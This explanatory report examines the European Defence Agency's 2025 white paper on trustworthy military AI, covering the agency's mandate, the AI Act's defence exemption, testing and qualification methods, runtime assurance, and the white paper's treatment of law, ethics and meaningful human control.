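# The European Defence Agency and trustworthy military AI

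## What is the European Defence Agency, and why does it work on AI?

The European Defence Agency (EDA) is the European Union body through which national defence ministries plan, research and buy military equipment together. EU governments founded it in 2004, its offices are in Brussels, and all 27 member states take part. It has worked on artificial intelligence since at least 2020. The main public result of this work so far is *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper in which a volunteer working group considers how armed forces could decide whether they should rely on an AI system.

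The EDA's advice on AI is not binding. Some EU agencies regulate, such as the aviation safety agency, which certifies aircraft designs, but the EDA has no comparable power over weapons.

### Mandate and governance

Article 42(3) of the Treaty on European Union, reprinted in the European Defence Agency's *Annual Report 2025*, sets out the agency's task. The agency identifies what armed forces need and promotes measures to meet those needs. It also helps strengthen the defence industry and define a European armaments policy, and it helps the Council (the EU institution in which national ministers meet) judge whether military capabilities are improving. This role is advisory, and nothing in the article lets the agency license a weapon, forbid one, or order a ministry to buy one.

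The agency divides its work into five core tasks, which it updated in 2024:

1. Identifying the capabilities that member states' forces need in common. The current list has 22 priorities.
2. Organising joint research, technology and innovation. At the end of 2025 the agency had 52 research projects in its portfolio and another 82 under negotiation.
3. Harmonising military requirements and developing equipment jointly. In 2025 this meant 35 projects with a total value of €260 million.
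4. Pooling demand, so that several countries can buy the same thing together.
5. Helping defence ministries to present a coherent position when the EU makes other policy that affects them.

Most of the work on AI falls under research and innovation. The agency runs it largely through standing expert groups called CapTechs and an innovation hub called HEDI.

Defence ministers sit on the Steering Board, which makes the agency's decisions. The EU's High Representative for foreign and security policy, currently Kaja Kallas, chairs the board and heads the agency. The chief executive, André Denk, manages the staff. Ministries fund the agency and choose which projects to join. The European Defence Agency (2025) described itself as a facilitator for ministries "willing to engage in collaborative capability projects".

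The agency does not command forces either. The EU Military Committee, which brings together the 27 national chiefs of defence, steers EU military operations. According to the European Defence Agency's *EDA and EU Military Committee deepen cooperation as Agency's role expands* (2026), the committee's September 2026 visit to the agency was its first since 2011.

The white paper's list of stakeholders in military AI is a little misleading because it classes the agency, NATO and standards organisations as "regulatory bodies". All of them can influence how a ministry tests a system, but the EDA has no regulations to enforce.

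### Size, and the 2026 expansion

On 17 November 2026 ministers gave the agency a budget of €78 million for 2027, 8.7% more than in 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *EU agrees on eight areas for defence cooperation* (2026). The European Defence Agency's *EU defence spending* (2026) projects that the member states' own defence spending will reach €454 billion in 2026. The agency's 2027 budget is about 17 cents for every €1,000 of that projected 2026 spending.

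That comparison somewhat understates the agency's reach, because the countries that join a project pay for it separately. The research projects running or planned at the end of 2025 were worth €788 million in total. That sum covers several years, while member states expect to spend €20 billion on defence research and development in 2026 alone. The agency can influence how ministries spend their money, but it has little of its own for testing AI.

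EU leaders called for a stronger agency in October 2025. At the agency's annual conference the following January, Kallas said that "EDA needs to lead, not just facilitate" and that governments that want a strong agency must provide the means (European Defence Agency, *Kallas presses EDA to move from support to leadership in EU defence*, 2026).

On 12 May 2026 defence ministers agreed to strengthen the agency in three steps over three years, and endorsed the first. The European Defence Agency announced that it will run more "operational experimentation" campaigns, which are field trials meant to bring new technology into service faster, and set up a procurement centre for contracted services and off-the-shelf equipment, to work alongside national procurement agencies. Gessant (2026) reports in *European Defence Agency aims to have complete picture of its strengthening* that Denk put the staff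 at 235 in December 2025 and expected about 50 more by the end of 2026. Denk also planned to bring the later steps, for 2027 and 2028, to the Steering Board in September.

The European Defence Agency's *Latest news* reports that member states approved the strengthening on 28 September 2026. It also lists an experimentation campaign on land and air defence that began in Portugal that month, and plans for more drone testing and exercises in 2027.

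More field trials would likely produce more evidence about AI systems, because soldiers would use them outside the laboratory more often and engineers would see where they fail. But none of the five lines of action that ministers considered in May would let the agency accept or reject a system on a country's behalf, and Denk stressed that member states remain "firmly in the driving seat".

### The AI Act's military exclusion

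The EU has a binding law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses outright and requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The Act does not cover missile-defence systems, though readers might expect them to count as high-risk.

The Act does not apply to AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption covers any kind of organisation, so a private contractor working only for an army is exempt just as the army is. The Act also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

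The word "exclusively" matters because a lot of AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military customers. Suppose a company sells the same image-recognition software to a navy and to a commercial port. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act covers the software because one of its purposes is civilian, and the company must comply with whatever duties apply to that kind of system. The navy may still use it for military purposes, and that use stays outside the Act.

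The recital also covers a system that starts out as purely military. If an army's drone software later helps a civilian rescue service search for flood victims, the Act applies to the new use. The organisation that puts the software to that use must make sure the software complies, unless it already does.

The legal basis for the exclusion is that the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. The recital also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That law binds states in war whatever tools they use, but it does not specify how many test images an engineer needs or what error rate a commander may accept. No dedicated treaty supplies these details, and Clapp (2025), in *Defence and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, noted the absence of a unified international framework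 for military AI. The Parliament has called for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons, but it cannot impose one.

Voluntary standards supply some of the missing detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE publish standards on AI vocabulary, robustness, transparency and ethical design. A supplier of purely military AI has to follow them only if another law or a customer requires it. A ministry can do this by writing a standard into a contract. The white paper's working group regards civilian standards as a starting point and believes military systems must also meet strict requirements for security, resilience and performance when an enemy is trying to make them fail.

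So most of the burden falls on the defence ministries. The working group gives another reason for this. When a military customer takes over an AI system, the supplier usually transfers the risk along with ownership, because the use of force is a prerogative of the state. A ministry that accepts a poorly tested system therefore cannot simply return the risk to the supplier.

A coordinating agency could help here, even without legal powers. Twenty-seven ministries face much the same question. If each invents its own tests, suppliers will have to prove the same product repeatedly, and armed forces will find it hard to rely on each other's evidence. The EDA similarly warns that increasing national defence spending without coordination may deepen fragmentation.

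The AI Act is a civilian law, but the working group borrowed its definition of an AI system, and Clapp reported that some experts expect the Act to shape later debate on military rules.

### The AI action plan and its missing update

The agency's work on trustworthy AI is part of its Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence for Defence. The plan was still in preparation in September 2020, when the agency held an online workshop on military AI for more than 230 participants, including industry representatives and experts from 20 member states. Army Recognition's *European Defence Agency workshop with industry on Artificial Intelligence* reported that the agency had been giving its Steering Board papers to prepare for an action plan and a strategic research agenda that would set out topics for joint work. It is unclear when ministers adopted the plan, but it was in place by October 2024, when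 the working group completed a first draft of the white paper under it.

The agency's early aims were modest: to establish a common set of AI references and terms, so that countries could identify areas for cross-border research, and to develop the areas that mattered most for Europe's strategic autonomy. Panagiotis Kikiras, then its head of technology and innovation, was wary of inflated hopes, recalling in *Artificial intelligence joint quest for future defence applications* decades of "crazy predictions that have promised so much, only to fade away".

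Two ministries cannot easily fund a project on "autonomy" together if each means something different by the word. The agency keeps a taxonomy of defence technologies, a shared vocabulary sorted into categories, as part of its Overarching Strategic Research Agenda. Version 2.0 has a chapter on AI, but the working group found that it contained little about trustworthiness. The group proposed to start filling the gap by describing AI under technical, operational and military headings.

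Under the action plan, the white paper was meant to address trusted AI and the requirements for verifying, validating and certifying it. Of its 16 named authors, ten came from companies, including Airbus, Thales and the missile maker MBDA. Three came from defence ministries (two from Italy's, one from Romania's), two from universities and one from the agency. This is a good mix for engineering knowledge, but it also means that prospective suppliers had a large part in drafting advice on how customers should judge their products.

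EU defence ministries did not take on the recommendations in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, even if they approved the paper. Its introduction states that the recommendations create no "commitment or obligation" for member states, and offers the whole document as food for thought. TU Delft's research portal says the ministries approved the paper on 9 December 2024, but the paper's version history gives that as the date it was submitted for their approval.

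The working group expected the recommendations to feed, in part, into a "proposed" version 2.0 of the action plan. As of early December 2026, there is no public record that anyone has adopted such a version. The European Defence Agency's list of publications from October 2024 to September 2025 includes the white paper and a separate action plan on autonomous systems, but no new AI plan. The agency's annual report for 2025 still refers to the "Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence" without a version number. This does not prove that the work has stopped, because ministries may have agreed an update without publishing it. But without a published text, outsiders cannot check which of the white paper's ideas were kept.

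### Four terms for checking a system

Verification, validation, qualification and certification all concern whether a system is good enough, and people often use the terms loosely. An invented example helps to show how they differ. A navy wants software that finds mines in sonar images, and its contract requires the software to detect 95% of certain types of mine on a sandy seabed.

**Verification** checks the system against its stated requirements. Engineers run the software on sonar images of sandy seabeds where they already know the mines' locations. If it finds 96 out of 100 mines, it meets the requirement.

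**Validation** checks whether the requirements suit the intended use. When the navy tries the software in the waters it has to clear, where the seabed is rocky and full of scrap metal, the software overwhelms the crew with false alarms. It passed verification but fails validation because the contract described the wrong seabed and set no limit on false alarms.

**Qualification** is the formal process of showing that the finished product is fit for service. After the navy has corrected the requirements and the supplier has improved the software, the supplier installs it on the ship's computers and shows that it works amid the heat, vibration and electrical interference of a real vessel. The responsible authority examines the evidence and decides whether to accept the software.

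**Certification** is an authority's formal statement that the system complies with a named set of rules. For the mine-finder, it might come with limits, such as a maximum depth or a requirement that a trained operator confirm each detection. Countries and branches of the armed forces differ on where qualification ends and certification begins, and some systems go through only one.

The supplier can do most of the verification alone. Validation needs the people who will use the system, and the last two steps need an authority willing to sign a decision. The EDA can help ministries agree on what evidence to ask for, but the signature has to come from a national authority or another body with the legal power to give it.

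## How would a military AI system be shown to be trustworthy?

The white paper's working group proposes that suppliers prove a system's trustworthiness one property at a time, and keep proving it for as long as the system is in service. The group started with material from a workshop the agency held in September 2023, which drew more than 200 participants and 50 proposals from industry and academia. Six sub-groups then drafted the text in parallel, and a reader can often tell that different people wrote the chapters.

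### The proposed acquisition process

In the European Defence Agency's white paper, the group proposes a process for ministries that buy AI systems:

1. The project team identifies what could go wrong.
2. It links each risk to one or more of 45 "trustworthiness properties", such as accuracy, robustness and traceability.
3. It chooses metrics for those properties, so that trials can later show whether the risk has fallen.
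4. The supplier builds mitigations into the design before the critical design review, at which the customer examines the detailed design.
5. Testers measure the same properties in trials, and the people responsible decide whether they can accept the residual risk, meaning whatever risk remains.

The timing of the fourth step matters most. If the team finds before the review that a camera alone is not enough, the supplier can still add a second sensor. After the review, adding one may require rebuilding hardware and renegotiating the contract.

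The 45 properties cover the data, the model, the whole system and the organisation around it. Some have an exact measure. Availability, for example, is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. A system that runs for 95 hours between failures and takes five hours to restore is available 95% of the time.

### Following one risk through: data drift

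The European Defence Agency's annex on risk assessment gives ministries a basic list of risks to start from, with the possible damage, the relevant properties and some mitigations for each. One of the risks is data drift, which happens when the world changes after engineers have trained a model.

The white paper gives the example of an air force that uses software on a fighter aircraft to pick out anti-aircraft missile batteries in images. Overnight, the enemy covers the batteries with vegetation. The model has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it now misses many of the batteries.

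The annex links data drift to explainability, maintainability, reliability and robustness. To mitigate drift, it suggests monitoring the model after deployment and retraining it on new data. Engineers can sometimes retrain a model on the machine that uses it, but the machine may lack the computing power and there may be no one supervising what the model learns. The machine can instead send its new data to a central station for retraining.

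For reliability, the European Defence Agency's annex on properties lists five things to test. For the missile-battery software they would be:

- how well it performs on images like those in its training data
- how well it performs on images that differ somewhat, such as batteries under a few branches
- whether it can flag an image that is very different from its training data
- whether its confidence is accurate, so that about 80% of the detections it reports with 80% confidence are correct
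- how well it copes with images that an enemy has altered to cause errors.

The group took this list from an article with the discouraging title *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*.

The choice of score also matters. The annex cautions that plain accuracy is a poor guide when one class is rare, as missile batteries are, and recommends the F1 score instead. F1 combines precision (the share of reported batteries that are real) with recall (the share of real batteries that the software finds):

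F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 sections of an image, ten of which contain a battery.

| | Before camouflage | After camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries found | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False alarms | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Precision | 75% | 40% |
| Recall | 90% | 20% |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.27 |

Accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, even though the software goes from finding nearly every battery to missing most of them. If the contract required only 98% accuracy, the software would still pass.

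In trials, testers would calculate these scores again with the mitigations in place. If retraining brought recall back to 80%, the software would still miss one battery in five. Someone has to decide whether pilots should fly with this residual risk.

### The W-shaped lifecycle

The acquisition process helps a ministry decide what evidence to ask for. The group borrowed a model from civil aviation for the engineering work that produces this evidence. The model appears in a concept paper from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) and in a draft standard, ED-324.

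Engineers traditionally draw the development of a system as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design, and up the right side, testing at each level. The W joins two Vs, one for work on a development computer and one for the hardware that goes into the field. Before starting either, engineers define the whole system and analyse its safety and security, as they would for a system without AI.

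On the development computer, they then:

1. write requirements for the AI component and define its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it should work in, such as terrain, weather and types of target
2. collect and prepare data, with separate sets for training, validation and independent testing
3. train and compare candidate models, and shrink the chosen one if it is too large for the aircraft's computer
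4. test the result against the requirements, including properties such as stability and robustness.

On the fielded hardware, they:

5. decide how to divide the component between pieces of software and hardware
6. develop those pieces, using existing rules for aircraft software and electronics where possible
7. test each piece on the hardware
8. put the pieces together and test the whole.

Symbolic AI, which works from rules and stored knowledge, goes through the same steps. Its developers organise knowledge instead of training data, and can sometimes check its logic with formal proofs.

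Engineers have to test on the fielded hardware because a model may behave differently there. Shrinking a model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, can change its outputs. Timing also matters, because a detection is not much use if it arrives after the aircraft has flown within range of the missiles. Processor cores that share memory can slow each other down, which makes it hard to establish the longest time a calculation could take.

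The group also insists that engineers test a model together with its pre-processing and post-processing. Pre-processing prepares the input, for instance by resizing an image. Post-processing turns the model's output into a form the rest of the system can use. Suppose the missile-battery model gives a partly hidden battery a confidence of 55%, and the post-processing discards everything below 60%. A test of the model alone might count this as a detection, but the battery would not appear on the pilot's screen.

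### Six phases of test and evaluation

Test and evaluation runs alongside this work in six phases. The team first sets measurable objectives, then gathers data and trains the model. Third, it tests the system in simulation or other controlled conditions and checks that the requirements make sense. Field tests and live exercises follow. Engineers then use the results to improve the model and the design, and the team carries out a final validation before deployment.

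The improvements in the fifth phase produce a system that nobody has yet tried in the field. The group gives no rule for how large a change should require new field trials, so a ministry would be wise to put one in the contract.

The agency already has a network of more than 300 military test centres, and the group recommends working out which of them could test AI.

The European Defence Agency's annex on frameworks and toolkits describes a more detailed process with ten levels, from first principles to monitoring in service, and a review at the end of each. It also describes testing products from Ansys and IABG, two companies whose staff helped to write the white paper. The products may well be good, but including them is a little awkward because the group calls for "product-neutral" evaluations.

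### Retraining before the next mission

A civil airliner's operational design domain is fairly stable because the rules it flies under change slowly and with plenty of notice, but in war the enemy deliberately changes the domain and may do so overnight.

To update the missile-battery software in full, engineers would have to revise the operational design domain, collect and label new images, retrain the model, test it on the development computer, move it to the aircraft's hardware and test it again. The responsible authority would then have to examine the evidence and accept the new version. The air force in the example has only until the next day's mission, and the group recognises that repeating the whole cycle may take too long to meet such a deadline.

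It proposes **incremental qualification**, in which engineers make frequent small updates and an authority accepts each one without starting over. The system would be tested in defined stages under controlled conditions, then gradually introduced into live missions, and the results would inform later updates. However, the group does not specify which tests engineers could safely skip. It writes that new approaches "need to be invented" with the approving authorities, who would have to weigh the safety of the system and its users against the needs of the mission.

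The authority could plausibly agree in advance what may change overnight. Engineers might be allowed to retrain the model but not to alter the post-processing or the connection to the weapons. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of automatic tests that included the old images, because a model retrained on camouflaged batteries could start to miss bare ones or mistake ordinary bushes for batteries. If the new version failed, the aircraft would fly with the previous one, whose weakness the pilots would know.

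Even this requires pictures of the camouflaged batteries, which the software has just failed to find. Someone would have to locate them by other means and label the images before morning. Otherwise, engineers could add artificial vegetation to older pictures and hope it resembles the real camouflage.

The white paper is inconsistent about how urgent this problem is. The chapter on testing presents rapid updating as an important and distinctive feature of defence AI. A later passage, about enemies who paint their tanks pink, treats deception as a remote concern when autonomous vehicles still cannot drive across country without GPS. The chapter on testing is more persuasive, since camouflage is cheap and armies already use it.

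### Runtime assurance

The group distinguishes development assurance, the evidence a team gathers before fielding a system, from **runtime assurance**, which means monitoring and limiting the system in use. It expects AI and autonomy to shift the balance towards runtime assurance because they make it harder to test everything in advance.

A runtime monitor might check whether conditions are still within the operational design domain. If they are not, the system could alert the operator, switch to a backup or shut down some of its functions. A watchdog timer can intervene when software stops responding. The group also suggests that an independent monitor that could reliably detect unintended behaviour might justify using a non-European AI component.

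This would help with some kinds of data drift, such as fog or an unfamiliar landscape, but it might not help much with the missile batteries. Camouflage is meant to look like ordinary vegetation, which is common in the training images, so the monitor may detect nothing unusual. A missed battery does not set off an alarm either. Comparing the camera's results with those of a radar would probably be more useful, unless the enemy has hidden the batteries from radar too.

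Monitors need testing too. Crews will learn to ignore a monitor that raises too many false alarms, and switching to a backup in the middle of an attack may itself be dangerous. The group lists several problems that still need research, including how to monitor a swarm of drones, how to resist cyberattacks and how to do all this with limited computing power and energy. Until there is more progress on these problems, runtime assurance is better used to supplement testing before deployment than to reduce it.

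### Problems with the method

The properties defined in the annex overlap. It defines interpretability partly as explainability, which it lists separately. Its tests for reliability include resistance to hostile inputs, which is also part of robustness. The metric for model correctness is accuracy, which is also a listed property. A supplier could therefore offer one test result as evidence for several properties, which would make its case look stronger than it is. The list also includes certification, which is more a process than a property, and takes its definition of "quality" from an OECD handbook on education statistics.

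The annex gives no metric for 14 of the 45 properties, including predictability, autonomy and protection against reverse engineering. Where it does give a metric, it sets no general score that a system must reach.

There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, because software that sorts spare parts can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in a missile-warning system. The group advises project teams to adapt metrics to the context, and points out that an error in one frame of a video may not matter, while the same error in the only available photograph would. The agency could still make results easier to compare by publishing suggested thresholds for a few common uses.

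Military data are scarce and often secret, incomplete or out of date, which limits what any test can prove. Suppose testers have 30 representative images of a rare missile launcher, and the software finds the launcher in every one. At the usual 95% confidence level, this shows only that the software misses fewer than about 10% of such launchers. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, the testers would need about 300 images without a single miss.

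The group recommends synthetic data and "frugal" models, which need fewer examples because they build on models trained for related tasks, such as civil protection. Frugal models ease the shortage of training data, but testers need as many images as before. Synthetic images could fill the gap, but someone would first have to check that they were realistic, which requires some real images.

The group found that most work on standards for trustworthy AI was still restricted to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The missile-battery software would fit this description. But a drone might learn to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that usually takes place in simulation. According to the European Defence Agency's annex of use cases, simulation lets engineers create rare situations, but they may struggle to show that it represents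 the real world accurately. It may also be hard to give the operator the drone's whole path in advance.

### General-purpose models

The method is even harder to apply to general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The group recommends that Europe develop a standard framework for evaluating their use in mission planning, threat analysis and decision support. Evaluators would assess accuracy, transparency, robustness and compliance with legal and ethical requirements. They would also check whether a model invents information or puts secret data at risk, and consider the safeguards around it, such as monitoring and human oversight. The group suggests adapting the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to defence.

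These are sensible topics, but the recommendation includes no test procedures. The W-shaped lifecycle also begins with an operational design domain, and it is unclear what that would be for a planning assistant that officers can ask about anything. A ministry could make the problem more manageable by testing and approving a model for only one narrow task, such as summarising maintenance reports.

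### Standards since the white paper

The European Defence Agency's annex on standards, published in May 2025, lists 56 standards, 28 of which were unfinished at the time. One of the unfinished standards was ED-324, the aviation standard behind the W-shaped lifecycle, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together. It has since fallen behind schedule. Their August 2025 presentation to the US aviation regulator, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

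The first edition will cover only supervised learning done offline, before the system enters service. The committee plans to publish an analysis of what is missing for reinforcement learning by the end of June 2027. It has finished a taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which defines terms but does not give guidance. One of the committee's chairs, Fateh Kaakai of Thales, also co-wrote the white paper.

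EASA is also working on civil rules. In September it was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

Defence ministries can borrow from this work, but it will not cover everything they need. Civil certification mainly checks whether an aircraft is safe to fly. A military aircraft must also be qualified as able to carry out its mission. The white paper treats surviving enemy fire as part of the mission and uses "safety" only for accidental hazards. Software that fails to detect missile batteries could therefore still meet every civil safety rule.

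The group recommends that experts select the civil standards that suit defence and identify where new ones are needed. It has already named scarce data and incremental qualification as two gaps. Neither appears in the title of any document on EUROCAE's list.

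## What does the white paper say about human control, law and ethics?

The working group's chapters on law, human factors and ethics cover whether an army may lawfully use a system and who should answer for a mistake that kills someone. Testing can show how often a system makes mistakes, but it cannot settle these questions. Each chapter has its own method, and a project team would largely have to work out for itself how to combine the methods.

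### The scenario method

Which rules apply to a military AI system depends on what it does and who uses it. In the European Defence Agency's white paper, the chapter on law therefore starts with a concrete scenario. The method comes from a 2023 paper by Liisa Janssens, a member of the group, and has five steps:

1. Combine a use case with a level of command: strategic (long-term planning), operational (carrying out the plan through particular campaigns) or tactical (day-to-day action, including on the battlefield).
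2. Work out which laws and standards apply to that scenario, and where new rules may be necessary.
3. Compare existing capabilities with these requirements, identify the gaps and select the rules that address them.
4. State the specific problem that AI should solve.
5. Assess what military advantage the system would bring within the rules.

Suppose an air base beside a town wants AI to help it stop small drones. At the tactical level, an operator may have only seconds to act, and debris could fall on houses. The team looks up the law of armed conflict, the base's rules of engagement and the rules for civilian airspace. It finds that operators cannot tell drones from birds quickly enough, which is a problem AI might solve. Finally, it estimates how many more drones the base could stop without ever firing over the town.

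The order is a little odd, because the team picks a use case that includes a particular type of AI before stating the problem. Starting with the problem would be safer, since the base might only need a better radar.

The group also uses "military advantage" loosely, to mean any strategic or operational benefit. The phrase has a narrower meaning in the law of armed conflict, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A system could make an army faster and cheaper to run and still lead it to carry out attacks that this rule forbids.

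For each system, the group wants a designated person, organisation or government body to bear full legal and ethical responsibility. Outsiders need information to check the armed forces' claims and enforce this responsibility, but armed forces have good reasons to withhold it. For example, if an air force published the conditions in which its software misses missile batteries, an enemy could learn how to hide them.

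The group raises this conflict between secrecy and transparency but does not resolve it. It recommends protocols that protect sensitive information while preserving "necessary transparency", but does not describe any. Its list of stakeholders suggests a partial answer, since it includes auditors, and judges who must be able to decide whether a system complies with the law. They could do this with security clearance and access to the test records, even if the public never saw those records.

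### People as the failsafe

Human factors is the study of how people work with equipment and each other, and how to design equipment and jobs around human limits. Designers often keep a person in the system as a backup in case the technology fails, but the group warns against relying solely on people as "the ultimate failsafe".

The white paper gives the example of an AI system that flies part of an aircraft's approach, which leaves the pilot out of practice. If a sudden change in the wind then makes the system switch itself off, the pilot has to take over at the hardest moment.

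The European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) describes a network of radars, cameras and microphones that watches for hostile drones. If some of the sensors fail, operators who are used to a full picture have to piece one together by talking to each other, which takes time. The annex predicts that this delay will make casualties more likely, and recommends that crews practise with different combinations of failures.

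The group wants to keep the human backup, but it wants designers to find out whether that person can cope, and it sets out 18 human-factors requirements. Designers should model what happens when an operator is tired, bored or incapacitated, or loses the connection. The interface should always make clear who has control. Armed forces should also adopt a "just culture", in which people who make honest mistakes get fair treatment and support, though malpractice still has consequences. The group argues that operators who expect unfair blame are less likely to make good decisions in time.

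These requirements came out of discussions among the group's members, who acknowledge that they did not follow a formal process for defining them. None of the requirements has a threshold that a tester could apply. But the underlying point is sound and relevant to the later dispute about human control, because a person who lacks the time and information to intervene is a weak safeguard.

### Value-based engineering

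The ethics chapter recommends **value-based engineering** for every military AI system. This procedure, set out in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, turns ethical concerns into design requirements.

The team first writes a plain-language description of the system, including its users, its data and its limits. It then asks the people the system affects, or their representatives, what good and harm it could do. To widen the search, they imagine the system in use all over the world. They name the values at stake and rank them. The team turns the most important values into "ethical value requirements" and meets each requirement with either a technical function or an organisational measure. Finally, it looks for risks that could prevent the system from meeting these requirements. A threat to a core value always counts as a high risk.

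For an armed drone, people who live near the front might rank their own safety first. The team could write a requirement that the drone must not attack near occupied homes. Engineers could program no-strike zones into it, and commanders could order a fresh check of the area before each launch.

A certified "value lead", who needs to understand both ethics and engineering, oversees this work. IEEE accredits value leads for a limited period and can withdraw the accreditation for misconduct. Candidates must also demonstrate personal integrity, which according to the group takes "a lifetime of practice", but how an examiner would test for that is unclear. The group does not specify whether a value lead could stop a project, and a value lead who works for the supplier might be reluctant to stop one.

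Consulting those affected is harder in defence than in most civilian projects, because nobody knows where a future war will be fought and therefore which residents to consult. The method allows an advocate to speak for people who cannot take part, but the advocate would have to guess what those people want.

### The EU's and NATO's lists of principles

The group prefers this procedure to the usual lists of ethical principles. It counts about 80 policy papers with such lists and finds the lists too abstract to help an engineer. The lists also leave out values that matter in defence, such as proportionality and self-protection, and do not help when two values conflict.

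Given this, it is surprising that the white paper also recommends that all design, testing and use follow one of these lists, the seven requirements published by the EU's expert group on AI in 2019: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability. Some of the resulting advice fits defence badly, such as the recommendation that people should be able to use AI products regardless of age or ability, which makes sense for a public website but not for a missile launcher.

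The two positions are compatible if the list is a minimum and value-based engineering fills in what the list omits. The group comes close to this view when it concedes that lists show what an organisation considers important. But it does not explain what a team should do if the people it consults rank surprise above transparency. It also calls for a new set of "Ethical Values for Defence", which could easily become another list.

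NATO's list also matters because most EU countries belong to the alliance. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles, which it reaffirmed in 2024: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They do not override members' existing legal obligations. They overlap heavily with the EU's requirements but leave out privacy and the environment. Governability is the closest match to human oversight, and includes being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. A weapon could arguably meet that principle without anyone approving each attack.

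### The impact analysis

The group also proposes a way to judge whether a particular use of AI is worth the risk. Analysts:

1. identify characteristics that could measure the system's effects
2. select the most relevant ones, usually putting human life first and cost second
3. describe the system, its purpose and the people involved
4. apply each characteristic and note the good and bad effects
5. decide whether the balance is acceptable.

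The white paper provides 31 characteristics for this purpose, and analysts can add the 45 trustworthiness properties and the 18 human-factors requirements. Each has a code, and the analyst adds O for an opportunity, R for a risk or N for a neutral effect. For example, MOP-03 stands for the preservation of human lives, so MOP-03:O means that the system could save lives.

In use case UC08 of the European Defence Agency's annex, an operator sends a drone with an autonomous weapon to disable targets or infrastructure. The drone could reach places that would otherwise require troops on the ground. The group also suggests that full autonomy could protect people, because commanders could instruct the weapon never to fire on humans within a certain area. However, operators may not know whether they or the drone is in control, or what the drone will do if the connection fails.

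Decoded, and without duplicates, the group's assessment looks like this:

| Coding | Characteristics |
|---|---|
| Opportunity only (5) | preservation of human lives; scope of missions; management of personnel; surprise; balance between safety and performance |
| Both (3) | ethics; acceptability of risk; cooperation between people and AI |
| Risk only (21) | controllability; accountability; explainability; governability; predictability; robustness; traceability; transparency; observability; recoverability; loss of human skill or control as AI takes over; social and economic stability; nine human-factors requirements |
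| Neutral | none |

The group stops before the last step and does not record whether the balance is acceptable. Counting the codes would not answer that question, because they have no weights, so surprise would count as much as human life, and because several of the risks overlap.

The coding of human life is also too optimistic. The European Defence Agency's *Human Factors Case Study Annex* (2025) tells the story of a drone operator who has to stop enemy armoured personnel carriers. The AI on her drone cannot tell friend from foe, partly because both sides use similar equipment, so she keeps autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. The carriers are moving fast and raising dust, which could confuse the AI. But a colleague has just lost the signal during a manual attack, so she selects a carrier, switches to autonomous mode and confirms the attack. Her video cuts out several hundred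 metres from the target. A teammate watching through another drone tells her that the carrier has stopped.

The story ends well for her side, but the annex acknowledges that the same technology could have killed friendly troops. Preservation of human lives should therefore count as both an opportunity and a risk. The promised safeguard for people is also doubtful here, since a personnel carrier usually has people inside, hidden from the drone's camera. Neither annex lists enemy soldiers among those the weapon affects, although the law protects them once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.

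If the drone had hit her own side, the operator might have felt guilty for the rest of her life. The annex calls her a possible "2nd victim" and recommends that the armed forces take collective responsibility. This would fit the demand for a designated responsible party if the armed force itself were that party.

### Meaningful human control

According to the Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway*, the phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. The general idea, as Heijnen (2024) describes it, is that people, rather than AI, should ultimately remain in control of military systems and morally responsible for them. The definition also affects funding, because the European Defence Fund restricts support for lethal autonomous weapons that lack such control.

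It is less clear what counts as an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense, which Perrin de Brichambaut (2025) quotes second-hand, uses the term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The drone in the story is a borderline case because the operator chose the carrier and the drone only completed the attack. UC08 mentions that a drone might "select new target" after losing its connection. If it did, the operator's confirmation of the first target would not cover the new one.

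The working group calls meaningful human control one of the most contentious parts of its subject. It cites a 2024 chapter by the philosopher Linda Eggert, who warns against treating such control as a solution to the moral and practical problems of autonomous weapons. The group wants AI to support human decisions, but accepts that some systems may have to operate without a person in the loop when time is short or when human intervention would be impractical or more dangerous. It asks for strict ethical guidelines and fail-safe mechanisms in these cases.

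Missile defence is the best argument for this position. If an operator has to approve each interception, the missile may arrive first. The white paper notes that Israel's Iron Dome and the close-range defences of ships are already exceptions to the rule that people make most decisions. Jamming creates a different problem, because a drone that needs a constant signal may be useless near the front.

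Some researchers also argue that human control need not be physical. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* reports the view of a researcher named Roff that processes, rules and institutions can control the use of force. Roff worries that insisting on physical control makes older and more harmful weapons look preferable just because a person fires them. Schraagen (2024), who edited the book containing Eggert's chapter, argues that no system is fully autonomous and that the limits on its autonomy make meaningful control possible. The case-study annex proposes a similar approach called "human-before-the-loop", in which commanders decide before launch what the drone may attack and what it must do if it loses contact.

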